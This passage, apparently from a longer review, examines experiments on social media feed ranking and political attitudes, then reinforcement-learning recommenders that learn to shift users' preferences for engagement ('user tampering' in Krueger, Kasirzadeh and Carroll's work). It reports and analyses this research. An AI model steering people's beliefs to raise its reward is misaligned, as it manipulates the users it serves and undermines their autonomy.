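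The criticism is less of a problem for the null result on attitudes. With its usual ranking, Facebook would have shown the control group more untrustworthy content, so switching to a chronological feed would have changed people's exposure to it less. In the like-minded experiment, both groups had ranked feeds under the same emergency rules, and the control group's share of like-minded content stayed stable throughout. The emergency changes do limit any claim about Facebook in ordinary times. The passage of time also limits such claims, as the title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates.

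### Treating one user at a time

Each experiment changed the feeds of scattered individuals whose friends kept the ordinary ranking. If friends influence each other, changing everyone's feed at once would have a larger effect. In an averaging model, how much larger depends on the weight people give their friends. With weights of 0.4 on the anchor, 0.3 on friends and 0.3 on the feed, changing one person's feed by 0.247 moves that person's opinion by 0.07. Changing everyone's feed by the same amount moves everyone's opinion by 0.11, about 1.4 times as much. The effect would be ten times as large only if people gave their friends a weight of 0.9.

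This calculation leaves out changes in what people and publishers post. Most of a Facebook feed comes from other users, who may write differently if their own feeds change, and publishers adapt to what the ranking promotes. An experiment on individuals can't capture either response. This was true even of the project's most drastic experiment, in which people deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*). They took part in politics less, mainly online, and knew less general news, but their friends were still on the platform.

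### Three months after years of use

Whether three months is too short depends on the update rule. With a daily content weight of 0.001 and no anchor, the undetectable gap of 0.03 standard deviations would grow to 0.15 after a year and 0.26 after two. With an anchor five times the content weight, the gap would never exceed 0.08, and a longer experiment would be wasted.

The experiment would be an even weaker test under a rule in which agreeable content keeps pushing people toward the extremes. American affective polarization rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in the four decades to 2020, or roughly 0.005 every 65 days. If like-minded content on Facebook caused all of this rise, cutting that content by a third would have prevented an increase of less than 0.002. The confidence interval extends to about 0.03, so the experiment could not have detected this effect. Better reasons to doubt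 that Facebook caused most of the rise are that it began well before social media and that, from 1996 to 2012, it was steepest among the groups least likely to use the internet.

Participants had also used Facebook for years before the experiments changed their feeds. Under plain averaging, this would not matter, because a reader who had fully adapted to the old feed would start adapting to the new one. It matters if earlier exposure formed the anchor, if repetition has reduced the content weight, or if opinions are already further apart than people's tolerance. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't capture these earlier effects, but reply that the results didn't differ by how long people had been on Facebook. This is evidence against an influence that builds up slowly over many years, but not against one that occurs mostly in the first few months, because nearly all the participants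 had used Facebook for longer than that. Nyhan and colleagues recommend experiments on new users.

For ethical reasons, they also only reduced like-minded content and never increased it. They point out that an increase might polarize people more than a reduction depolarizes them. The slanted recommendations on the copy of YouTube did increase like-minded content, but only for about 23 minutes.

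## The experiment that switched X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who had used it for years, so their null results can't show what happens when ranking is turned on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning ranking on and turning it off on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X users could choose between two feeds. The "For you" feed used an algorithm to rank posts and included some from accounts the user didn't follow, while the "Following" feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Because users could switch feeds themselves, the researchers didn't need X's cooperation.

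### Two experiments in one

The polling company YouGov recruited 4,965 Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 46% were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them $2.50 for staying on it and completing the final survey.

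Splitting the participants by their earlier feed gives two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, about half switched ranking on and the rest kept the chronological feed. Among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, about half switched ranking off. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, each switch moved people relative to those who kept their earlier feed.

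| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

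The first five effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. People who switched ranking on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

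The estimates for switching ranking on and off are not compatible with equal and opposite effects on the combined index. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 for switching ranking off, which excludes −0.12, the reverse of the effect of switching it on. A difference in significance alone would not establish this asymmetry. The estimate for switching ranking off is the more precise of the two because three times as many people started on the ranked feed.

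In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those who let a browser extension record their setting were on the assigned one. Gauthier and colleagues report similar effects after adjusting for compliance. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7% versus 20.9%), but the researchers calculated how much selective dropout could have distorted the estimates and found that it didn't explain the results.

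### What the ranked feed contained

The same extension recorded the first 100 posts a participant would see under each setting. A language model, Llama 3, then labelled the posts by political leaning and account type.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
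| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the ranked feed also averaged more likes, 13,212 against 2,781 in the unranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared each user's two feeds and estimated that ranking raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by 1.0 point.

If a conservative post counts as +1, a liberal one as −1 and anything else as 0, ranking moved the average position of the posts by only 0.019, about half as much as the chronological feed did in the Facebook experiment. Yet attitudes shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.06 on the scale from −1 to +1 if opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5, as assumed for Facebook. No averaging rule can produce a 0.06 change in opinion from a 0.019 change in the messages, even with a content weight of 1 and no anchor.

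One reason may be that the average over a whole feed is too crude an input. A few posts about Zelensky could change someone's view of him while hardly affecting the feed's overall balance, and posts by activists may be more persuasive than the news reports they replace. The calculation also leaves out changes in whom people follow.

Party differences are another problem for plain averaging. Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Yet the shift in attitudes came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. A tolerance would explain this, since most conservative posts are too far from a typical Democrat's opinion to influence it. The sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, so this is only weak support for the tolerance model.

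### The accounts people followed

Gauthier and colleagues also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. Switching ranking on increased people's following of conservative accounts by 0.17 standard deviations, and of conservative activists in particular by 0.18. It had no significant effect on their following of liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these.

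The new follows changed what people would see even without ranking. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched ranking on than for people who had never left the chronological feed. The estimate comes from the few hundred people who ran the extension at the end, and its 95% interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Before the experiment, the two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference.

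If liberal posts didn't change, 9 points would move the average position by 0.09, which is enough for an averaging rule to produce a shift of 0.06. But X would have to supply about two thirds of the total weight in people's long-run opinions, which is implausibly high for most users.

### A small model of the asymmetry

A simple model can show how followed accounts might produce the asymmetry. It is an illustration and does not come from Gauthier and colleagues. Let F(t) be the average position of the accounts a user follows in week t, and let A be the position of the content that ranking adds. With ranking on, added content makes up a share w of the feed, so the average position of what the user sees is

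S(t) = (1 − w) F(t) + w A

Each week the user follows some accounts and drops others, which moves the followed accounts a fraction δ of the way toward what the feed shows:

F(t+1) = F(t) + δ [S(t) − F(t)]

With ranking off, the user sees only followed accounts. Then S = F, and the followed accounts stay where they are.

Suppose w = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the followed accounts start at 0, and the added content is at 1. The distance between them then shrinks by 3% a week.

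| | Followed accounts | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before ranking | 0 | 0 |
| First week of ranking | 0 | 0.30 |
| After seven weeks | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Ranking switched off after seven weeks | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| After two years of ranking | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Ranking switched off after two years | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Switching ranking on immediately moves the feed by 0.30, while switching it off moves the feed by w(A − F), which is 0.24 after seven weeks but 0.01 after two years. An experimenter who switched ranking off for long-term users would find almost no change in content and therefore no change in opinion, even though ranking had produced nearly all of the feed's slant.

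The measured feeds partly match this. When long-term users switched ranking off, the shares of conservative and liberal content in their feeds didn't change significantly, but the mix of accounts changed to include more news outlets and fewer liberal activists.

The model is too simple in other ways. It assumes that users copy the average of what they see, but ranking raised the share of conservative posts in feeds by only 2.9 points, while the share in the chronological feeds of people who had newly started using ranking rose by 9.0 points. If both figures are about right, people choose selectively from what ranking shows them, and some conservatives follow many of the activists they come across.

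The model also lets every followed account change eventually. Suppose instead that half of them, such as friends and football clubs, never change and stay at 0. A long-term user's feed then settles at 0.46, and switching ranking off immediately cuts it to 0.23. As the user adjusts to the new feed, it falls further, reaching 0.16 after seven weeks. Opinions should start to follow a change this large. Followed accounts can therefore explain a complete lack of reversal only if they have adapted almost fully to the ranked feed, or if opinions are slow to return for some other reason.

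Polarization fell in a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook, but switching off Facebook's ranking did not reduce it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may be because deactivating an account removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking.

### Other explanations for the asymmetry

The researchers assigned feeds at random, but participants had chosen their earlier feeds themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the two groups to match on characteristics like these didn't remove the asymmetry. But as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, the groups may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control. People who deliberately avoided ranking might react to it more strongly than people who never thought about it.

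A content weight that fades with repetition would also produce the asymmetry, even if nobody followed any new accounts. People new to ranking would be seeing its content for the first time, and their attitudes would shift. Long-term users would already have stopped responding to that content, so removing it would not change their attitudes. The change in followed accounts supports the first explanation, but it doesn't show that the new follows caused the shift in attitudes, because the researchers didn't assign people accounts to follow.

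No participant in the experiment had ranking switched on for seven weeks and then off again. A trial that did this could restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half of the participants. If the newly followed accounts sustain the new opinions, people with restored lists should drift back toward their old views. If the content weight has faded instead, neither half's opinions should change.

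### Would the same happen elsewhere?

The direction of the effect may be specific to X, or even to X in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues think it depends on the platform owner's preferences, among other things. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), attributes it to engagement. He says the algorithm promotes whatever attracts reactions, which happened to be conservative content in this setting, and that it might move users in another country the other way.

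These explanations are compatible, and there is some evidence for each. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*, a 2022 study found that Twitter amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries before Elon Musk bought the company, so that difference can't be due to Musk. But the article's author and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Trump in July 2024, and that right-leaning accounts became more visible than progressive ones. A change in ranking could explain this sudden shift, although the news that month may also have increased interest in those accounts.

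A more recent audit covered 715 American users (24matins, *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère*, 2026). It found that X's algorithm promotes posts that conflict with users' own values, especially for left-leaning users (Petrova, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026). The suggested reason is that people reply to posts they dislike and the algorithm treats the replies as engagement. The news aggregator model assumes the opposite, that readers react mostly to articles they agree with. When replies count as engagement, the feedback loop can fill a liberal's feed with conservative posts without making the liberal any more conservative, which is roughly what Democrats experienced in 2023.

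Researchers can't settle the matter by inspecting the algorithm. X has published code for it, but a researcher quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* points out that the release omits the model needed to run it. The experiment also covered only active users, and people who seldom open X would presumably change their views less.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

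Switching a feed's ranking on or off changes many things at once, while a browser extension can change one kind of content and leave the rest of the ranking alone. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

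The extension sent each batch of posts from the "For you" feed to a server, where a language model scored the political ones on eight kinds of hostility. These included animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and such posts made up about 10.6% of the average feed. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 and left feeds unchanged for the first three. Of the 1,256 people who finished it, 727 took part in a trial that pushed hostile posts down the feed and 529 in a trial that added more. Each trial had its own control group.

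People then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals are wide and only just exclude zero, but the two trials had separate participants and found effects in opposite directions, which makes a fluke less likely. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

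Pushing hostile posts down removed about 91% of them, or nearly ten posts in every hundred. The other treatment increased them by 23%, or about two and a half posts in every hundred. Both treatments changed feelings by about the same amount, so each added post had between four and five times the effect of each removed one. The intervals are too wide to be sure of this ratio, and the added posts differed in that they came from other participants' feeds and agreed with the reader's politics. Still, the result somewhat supports the worry that increasing polarizing content has a larger effect than reducing it, which the Facebook researchers couldn't test.

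Unlike the experiment on X's own ranking, this one found that taking content away had an effect. The extension pushes down hostile posts from every account, including those the user already follows. In the small model, it changes S directly, whatever the value of F, so the accounts a user has followed over the years can't cancel the treatment. Piccardi and colleagues also surveyed people the day after the treatment ended, before any effect had much time to fade. In answers to questions inserted in the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 when people saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts when they saw more. The survey afterwards found no significant difference in emotions, so the effect on emotions was probably brief.

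### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether such effects last if the re-ranking continues. It used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The trial assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

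| Alternative ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of either party |
| Diverse Approval | replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties |
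| Add News | inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics |

Averaged over all five versions, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler toward their own. All five estimates were negative, but only two were significant on their own: Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and the version that both promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042). There was no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news, even among people who received extra news.

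The effect did not build up with time. Stray and colleagues found a smaller shift after six months than Piccardi's group had found after one week. If feelings had kept moving by two degrees a week, the shift would have reached about fifty degrees. The trials used different treatments and slightly different measures, and the extension couldn't reach people's phones, where they do most of their reading. Even so, the results fit a quick response that soon levels off, as a strongly anchored rule would predict. Stray and colleagues also suspect that they measured an equilibrium that would last as long as the ranking did. They expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed.

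The alternative rankings also changed daily use, which fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A ranking that reduces hostility therefore need not reduce the time people spend on a platform. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

Apart from X's own algorithm, the rankings in these experiments followed criteria the researchers had set in advance. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested the feedback loop in a controlled experiment, with rankings that updated as participants made choices. Compared with a neutral ranking, one that both personalized results and rewarded engagement increased polarization among the audience and led people to consume more extreme content. The comparison changed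 both features together, so it can't show the effect of either one alone.

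## A recommender trained for long-term engagement

The aggregator that learned from clicks took no account of how an article would change the reader. Reinforcement learning can overcome this limit. It is a family of training methods in which a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total. A recommender's action is the item or list it shows, and its reward is usually some measure of engagement. Later rewards normally count for less:

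total = r(0) + ρ r(1) + ρ² r(2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and ρ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. The planning horizon is how far ahead rewards still matter, roughly 1/(1 − ρ) steps. With ρ = 0.99, a click 100 steps away counts 37% as much as a click now. A myopic system has ρ = 0 and optimizes only the next response.

### Why changing the reader can pay

Take the reader with an anchor of +0.30 and suppose that early clicks have sent her to the other side. If the aggregator shows her only −1 articles, her opinion settles at −0.35 and she opens 67.5% of them. If it now switched permanently to +1 articles, she would open the first with a probability of only 32.5%. But her opinion would rise toward +0.65 and her click rate toward 82.5%. After n articles, the expected gain in clicks from switching is

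0.15n − 1.67(1 − 0.7ⁿ)

This is negative for the first ten articles and positive from the eleventh. A myopic system would therefore never switch, while one with a discount factor above about 0.89 would do better by switching. If the anchor and content weights were both a tenth as large, people would change more slowly, and the system would need a longer horizon to benefit from changing them. Breaking even would then take 107 articles and a discount factor above 0.987.

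The switch returns this reader to her original side, but at a more extreme position than her anchor. Her return is a coincidence, since the reward depends only on clicks. She clicks more because her new opinion makes her easier to satisfy.

### Incentives that a myopic system should miss

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways for a recommender to get better at predicting clicks. It can learn to predict its existing users better, or it can change its users so that they become easier to predict. It can do the second by driving away unpredictable users or by altering the interests of those who stay. The incentive to change users exists whenever doing so would improve performance, but a learner may be unable to detect that incentive. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and making a system myopic is one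 way to hide it.

They tested how well this works with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| | Defected last time | Cooperated last time |
|---|---|---|
| Defects now | −½ | +½ |
| Cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the present reward, while cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. A myopic agent should therefore defect, and simple myopic learners nearly always did. But many cooperated when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation was now raising their reward, although each learner's discount factor was still zero.

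Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is as good as defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In this simulation, showing users a topic always increases their interest in it, and users visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. Population-based training made click predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The user base typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Some change in interests was inevitable under these assumptions, so the relevant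 result is that population-based training increased it. This increase appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't take advantage of the incentive.

Companies may unintentionally select recommenders in a similar way. If a platform tests two myopic recommenders for months on separate groups of users and keeps the one with more engagement, it may select the one that changed its users in ways that raised engagement more. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. The rotation worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the news simulation.

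### A simulated political recommender

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a learner an explicitly long horizon. They use a causal diagram to show two routes from a recommendation to a reward. The user may click on the item, or the item may change the user's interests and so affect later clicks. If changing the user's interests in some way raises the expected reward, the system can learn to do so, which they call user tampering. They would establish that a system has learned to tamper by comparing its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect interests.

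In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Each right-wing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists don't change. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first.

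A Q-learning agent trained on five such users developed a strategy with three phases. It first showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles to identify their leaning. In the second quarter of the session it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely opened, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users and showed centrists centrist articles. The agent followed the same phases with users whose starting probabilities had not occurred in training.

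A longer horizon makes it easier to recover clicks lost at the start. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article first reduces expected clicks by 0.3. Over 30 recommendations, the recommender more than recovers this loss if the article raises her later chance of opening left-wing articles by more than 2.6%. Over five recommendations, the article would have to raise that chance by 19%.

This tactic works only if opposing views push people away. Kasirzadeh and Evans base that assumption partly on the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, but most of the other experiments don't support it. Without it, showing right-wing articles to left-wing users would only lose clicks. The incentive to change users' opinions doesn't depend on this assumption. In the aggregator model, the reader always moves toward the articles she sees, and changing her opinion still increases engagement.

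Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their agent with a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best record. This safer policy earned nearly as much reward, and they find it worrying that training consistently produced tampering anyway. But the result also means that tampering earned little extra in this environment, so a modest penalty might have been enough to prevent it.

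One remedy they discuss is to reward the recommender for the clicks it would have received if the user's interests had stayed the same. But people also change for their own reasons. Someone who takes up politics after moving to a new city would keep getting a feed suited to her old interests. A better remedy needs an estimate of baseline evolution, which is how her preferences would have changed without the system's influence.

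### Predicting the change before deployment

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this from records of past use, before a new recommender reaches anyone. The records contain the lists that users saw and the items they chose, but not their preferences. To connect the two, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model:

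P(user chooses item i) ∝ (share of i in the list) × exp(c vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the item's value under the user's current preferences, and c measures how consistently the user picks what they value. If half the items in a list are worth 1 and half are worth 0, the user picks one of the better items 73% of the time when c = 1 and 98% when c = 4.

A neural network takes a user's history as input and outputs a probability distribution over their current preferences. The choice model converts this distribution into a prediction of what the user will choose from the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the recorded choices, so the network learns how preferences change even though the data doesn't record them.

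The network can then simulate how users would respond to a recommender that nobody has used yet. At each step, the new recommender produces a list, the network samples a choice from it, and both are added to the simulated history. Averaging many such runs forecasts how preferences would change. A related network estimates each user's initial preferences and how they would have changed if a different recommender had been used from the start.

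Carroll and colleagues use these forecasts to penalize unwanted shifts. Let E be the total value of the items a user chooses, judged by their preferences at the time. Let A be the value of the same items judged by the user's initial preferences, and B their value judged by the preferences the user would have developed under a recommender that chose at random. The penalized objective is

E − w₁(E − A) − w₂(E − B)

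When w₁ and w₂ are both one third, this is (E + A + B)/3, the equal weighting that Carroll and colleagues use. The penalty measures how much less the user would have valued the same items without the change in preferences, rather than the size of that change.

### What the score measures

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. Users start near 130° and gradually adopt preferences that they expect future content to satisfy. The researchers made choices most consistent near 270°, with a weaker peak near 80°, so users near 270° produce the most engagement. The long-horizon policy drove users to the region around 270°. The myopic policy did so less strongly, and under random recommendations most users drifted toward 80°.

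The table gives average totals per user, calculated with full knowledge of how the simulated users change.

| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by current preferences (E) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Judged by initial preferences (A) | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Judged by random-recommender preferences (B) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
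| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon one. But the score is the sum of three judgements about the same items, not an independent measure of wellbeing. The penalized policies were also trained to maximize this score, so their high scores mainly show that the training worked. The unpenalized long-horizon policy was the best of the four when judged by current preferences alone. The penalty lowered engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few platforms would accept it willingly.

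The ranking is fairly robust to the choice of weights. The penalized long-horizon policy ranks above the unpenalized one if A and B each count for at least a fifth as much as E. The myopic policy ranks above the unpenalized long-horizon one only if each counts for at least a third as much.

On a real platform, nobody would know how users change, so policies would have to be trained and scored with the learned network. The two long-horizon policies that Carroll and colleagues trained this way had true scores of 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The network ranked them correctly but estimated the first at 7.17, more than twice its true score. It also overestimated the original unpenalized policy, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. These errors of 3.8 and 2.6 are about as large as the gap between the myopic and long-horizon policies, so the network might not reliably distinguish a bad recommender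 from a mediocre one. The overestimated policies were also the ones that moved users furthest, which are the most important to flag.

Even this test was easier than a real one. About half of the training records came from a recommender that behaved randomly 80% of the time, which helps the network predict the effects of random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues also gave the network the correct form of the choice model. The network's predictions remained good when the choice model's consistency values were somewhat wrong, but larger errors reduced their accuracy more.

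Real choices can't fully determine which choice model is right. Suppose someone picks the first of two equally common items 73% of the time. She may value it 1 point more than the second and choose with c = 1, or value it only 0.25 points more and choose with c = 4. If she later picks it 98% of the time, she may have come to like it more or become more consistent in her choices.

### Random recommendations as a baseline

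Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with someone who could see all available content and choose freely. In practice, they use random recommendations instead and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". But a random feed also influences opinions. It pulls the aggregator's reader toward neutral, so her "natural" opinion differs from her initial one. A random feed also depends on the platform's stock, so if most of its videos are about celebrities, most of the feed will be too.

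Another objection is that people may want their preferences to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users often consent to a recommender changing their preferences, so it isn't desirable to prevent all such influence. It proposes that systems learn meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about what they prefer. If a music service were penalized for changing users' tastes, it would be discouraged from helping someone who asked to learn to enjoy opera. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish removing an incentive to change people from adding an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer the former because good arguments should be able to change people's minds. A later section, on alignment when a system can change what people believe, compares how different objectives handle this problem.

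### Myopic recommenders change people too

A recommender with no incentive to change people can still change them, so making it myopic, which might seem simpler than estimating a baseline, may not prevent the change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies a user whose interest in an item rises by a fixed step after a click and falls by the same step when the user sees the item but doesn't click. Positive interest makes clicks more likely than not, so interest above zero tends to grow and interest below zero tends to fall further, with nothing in the model to pull it back.

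They compared five recommenders, each showing five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. One always showed the items whose appeal grew fastest, which maximized clicks in the long run. Another knew the user's current interests and showed the favourites. Two standard learning algorithms had to learn those interests from clicks, and the fifth recommender chose items at random. All except the random one soon narrowed their choices to about five items and kept increasing the user's interest in them, even though three of the four only followed current interests. The recommender that favoured fast-growing items did so quickest. Random recommendations also pushed interests outward, though much more slowly, which is another reason to doubt that a random feed is a neutral baseline.

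The result depends on interest having no anchor. In the aggregator model, which has one, opinions stop at a limit. The result also depends on clicks increasing interest. Jiang and colleagues drew the steps from a range centred on zero, so for about half of their items a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a topic. On average, interest in those items is pulled back toward zero. For items that do reinforce themselves, the best remedy they found was to keep adding new items and keep exploring at random, so that no item comes up indefinitely.

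### Attempts with real data

These papers are now several years old, and all their users were simulated. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) uses real records of people's interactions with books to track how their preferences shift. In one example, a reader's interest in children's books fell sharply. Such a record doesn't show why. The reader's children may have grown up, or the site may have stopped recommending such books. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) similarly notes that a method for learning the causes of preference change from data deals mainly with external causes, and not necessarily with the recommendations themselves.

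Separating these causes requires an experiment that varies the recommendations. *WatchLens* (2026) did this with live participants and 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. One group got recommendations from the same category as the current video, and the other got an even mixture. People watched for longer with the similar recommendations and returned to the main feed more often with the mixed ones. But the results describe behaviour within a session, so they don't show whether anyone's preferences changed.

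### How far platforms have gone

Platforms train recommenders for rewards beyond the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with a policy optimized only one step ahead, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. Reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. The horizon was a single session, which is long enough to reward changes in mood or momentary interest, but probably too short to reward slow changes in opinion that would increase engagement only after a hundred articles.

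Other recommenders are designed for longer-term engagement. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes one that aims to maximize the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou tested it on a fifth of its users in late 2024. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, an increase that the paper equates with millions of additional active users. Pinterest trained its recommender on labels that record whether people return to a saved image up to a week later. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), clicks on revisited images rose by about 1% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group.

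A recommender trained with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily optimize for the long term. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one that uses reinforcement learning to match users' preferences, which Kuaishou tested on 5% of the traffic in feeds with 400 million daily users. How much the recommender could gain by changing those users depends on how far into the future its reward extends. A platform may still measure only engagement even when the reward is meant to capture satisfaction. *MTRec* (2025) is designed to model the satisfaction that clicks miss, but its evidence of success on a live video platform is a 7% increase in viewing time.

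Engagement would rise in all these tests whether the new recommender matched people's existing preferences better or changed those preferences. A platform could distinguish the two by showing both groups the same random selection of items for a few days after the test. The groups' choices would then differ if the recommender had caused a lasting change in preferences, but not if it had only matched them better.

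## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot, unlike a recommended article, can answer the reader's latest objection. To measure how much these conversations change people's views, researchers have mostly paid participants to chat for about ten minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them.

### Conspiracy beliefs, lowered and raised

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model received each person's evidence, along with instructions to argue against the theory. A control group talked to it about something unrelated. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

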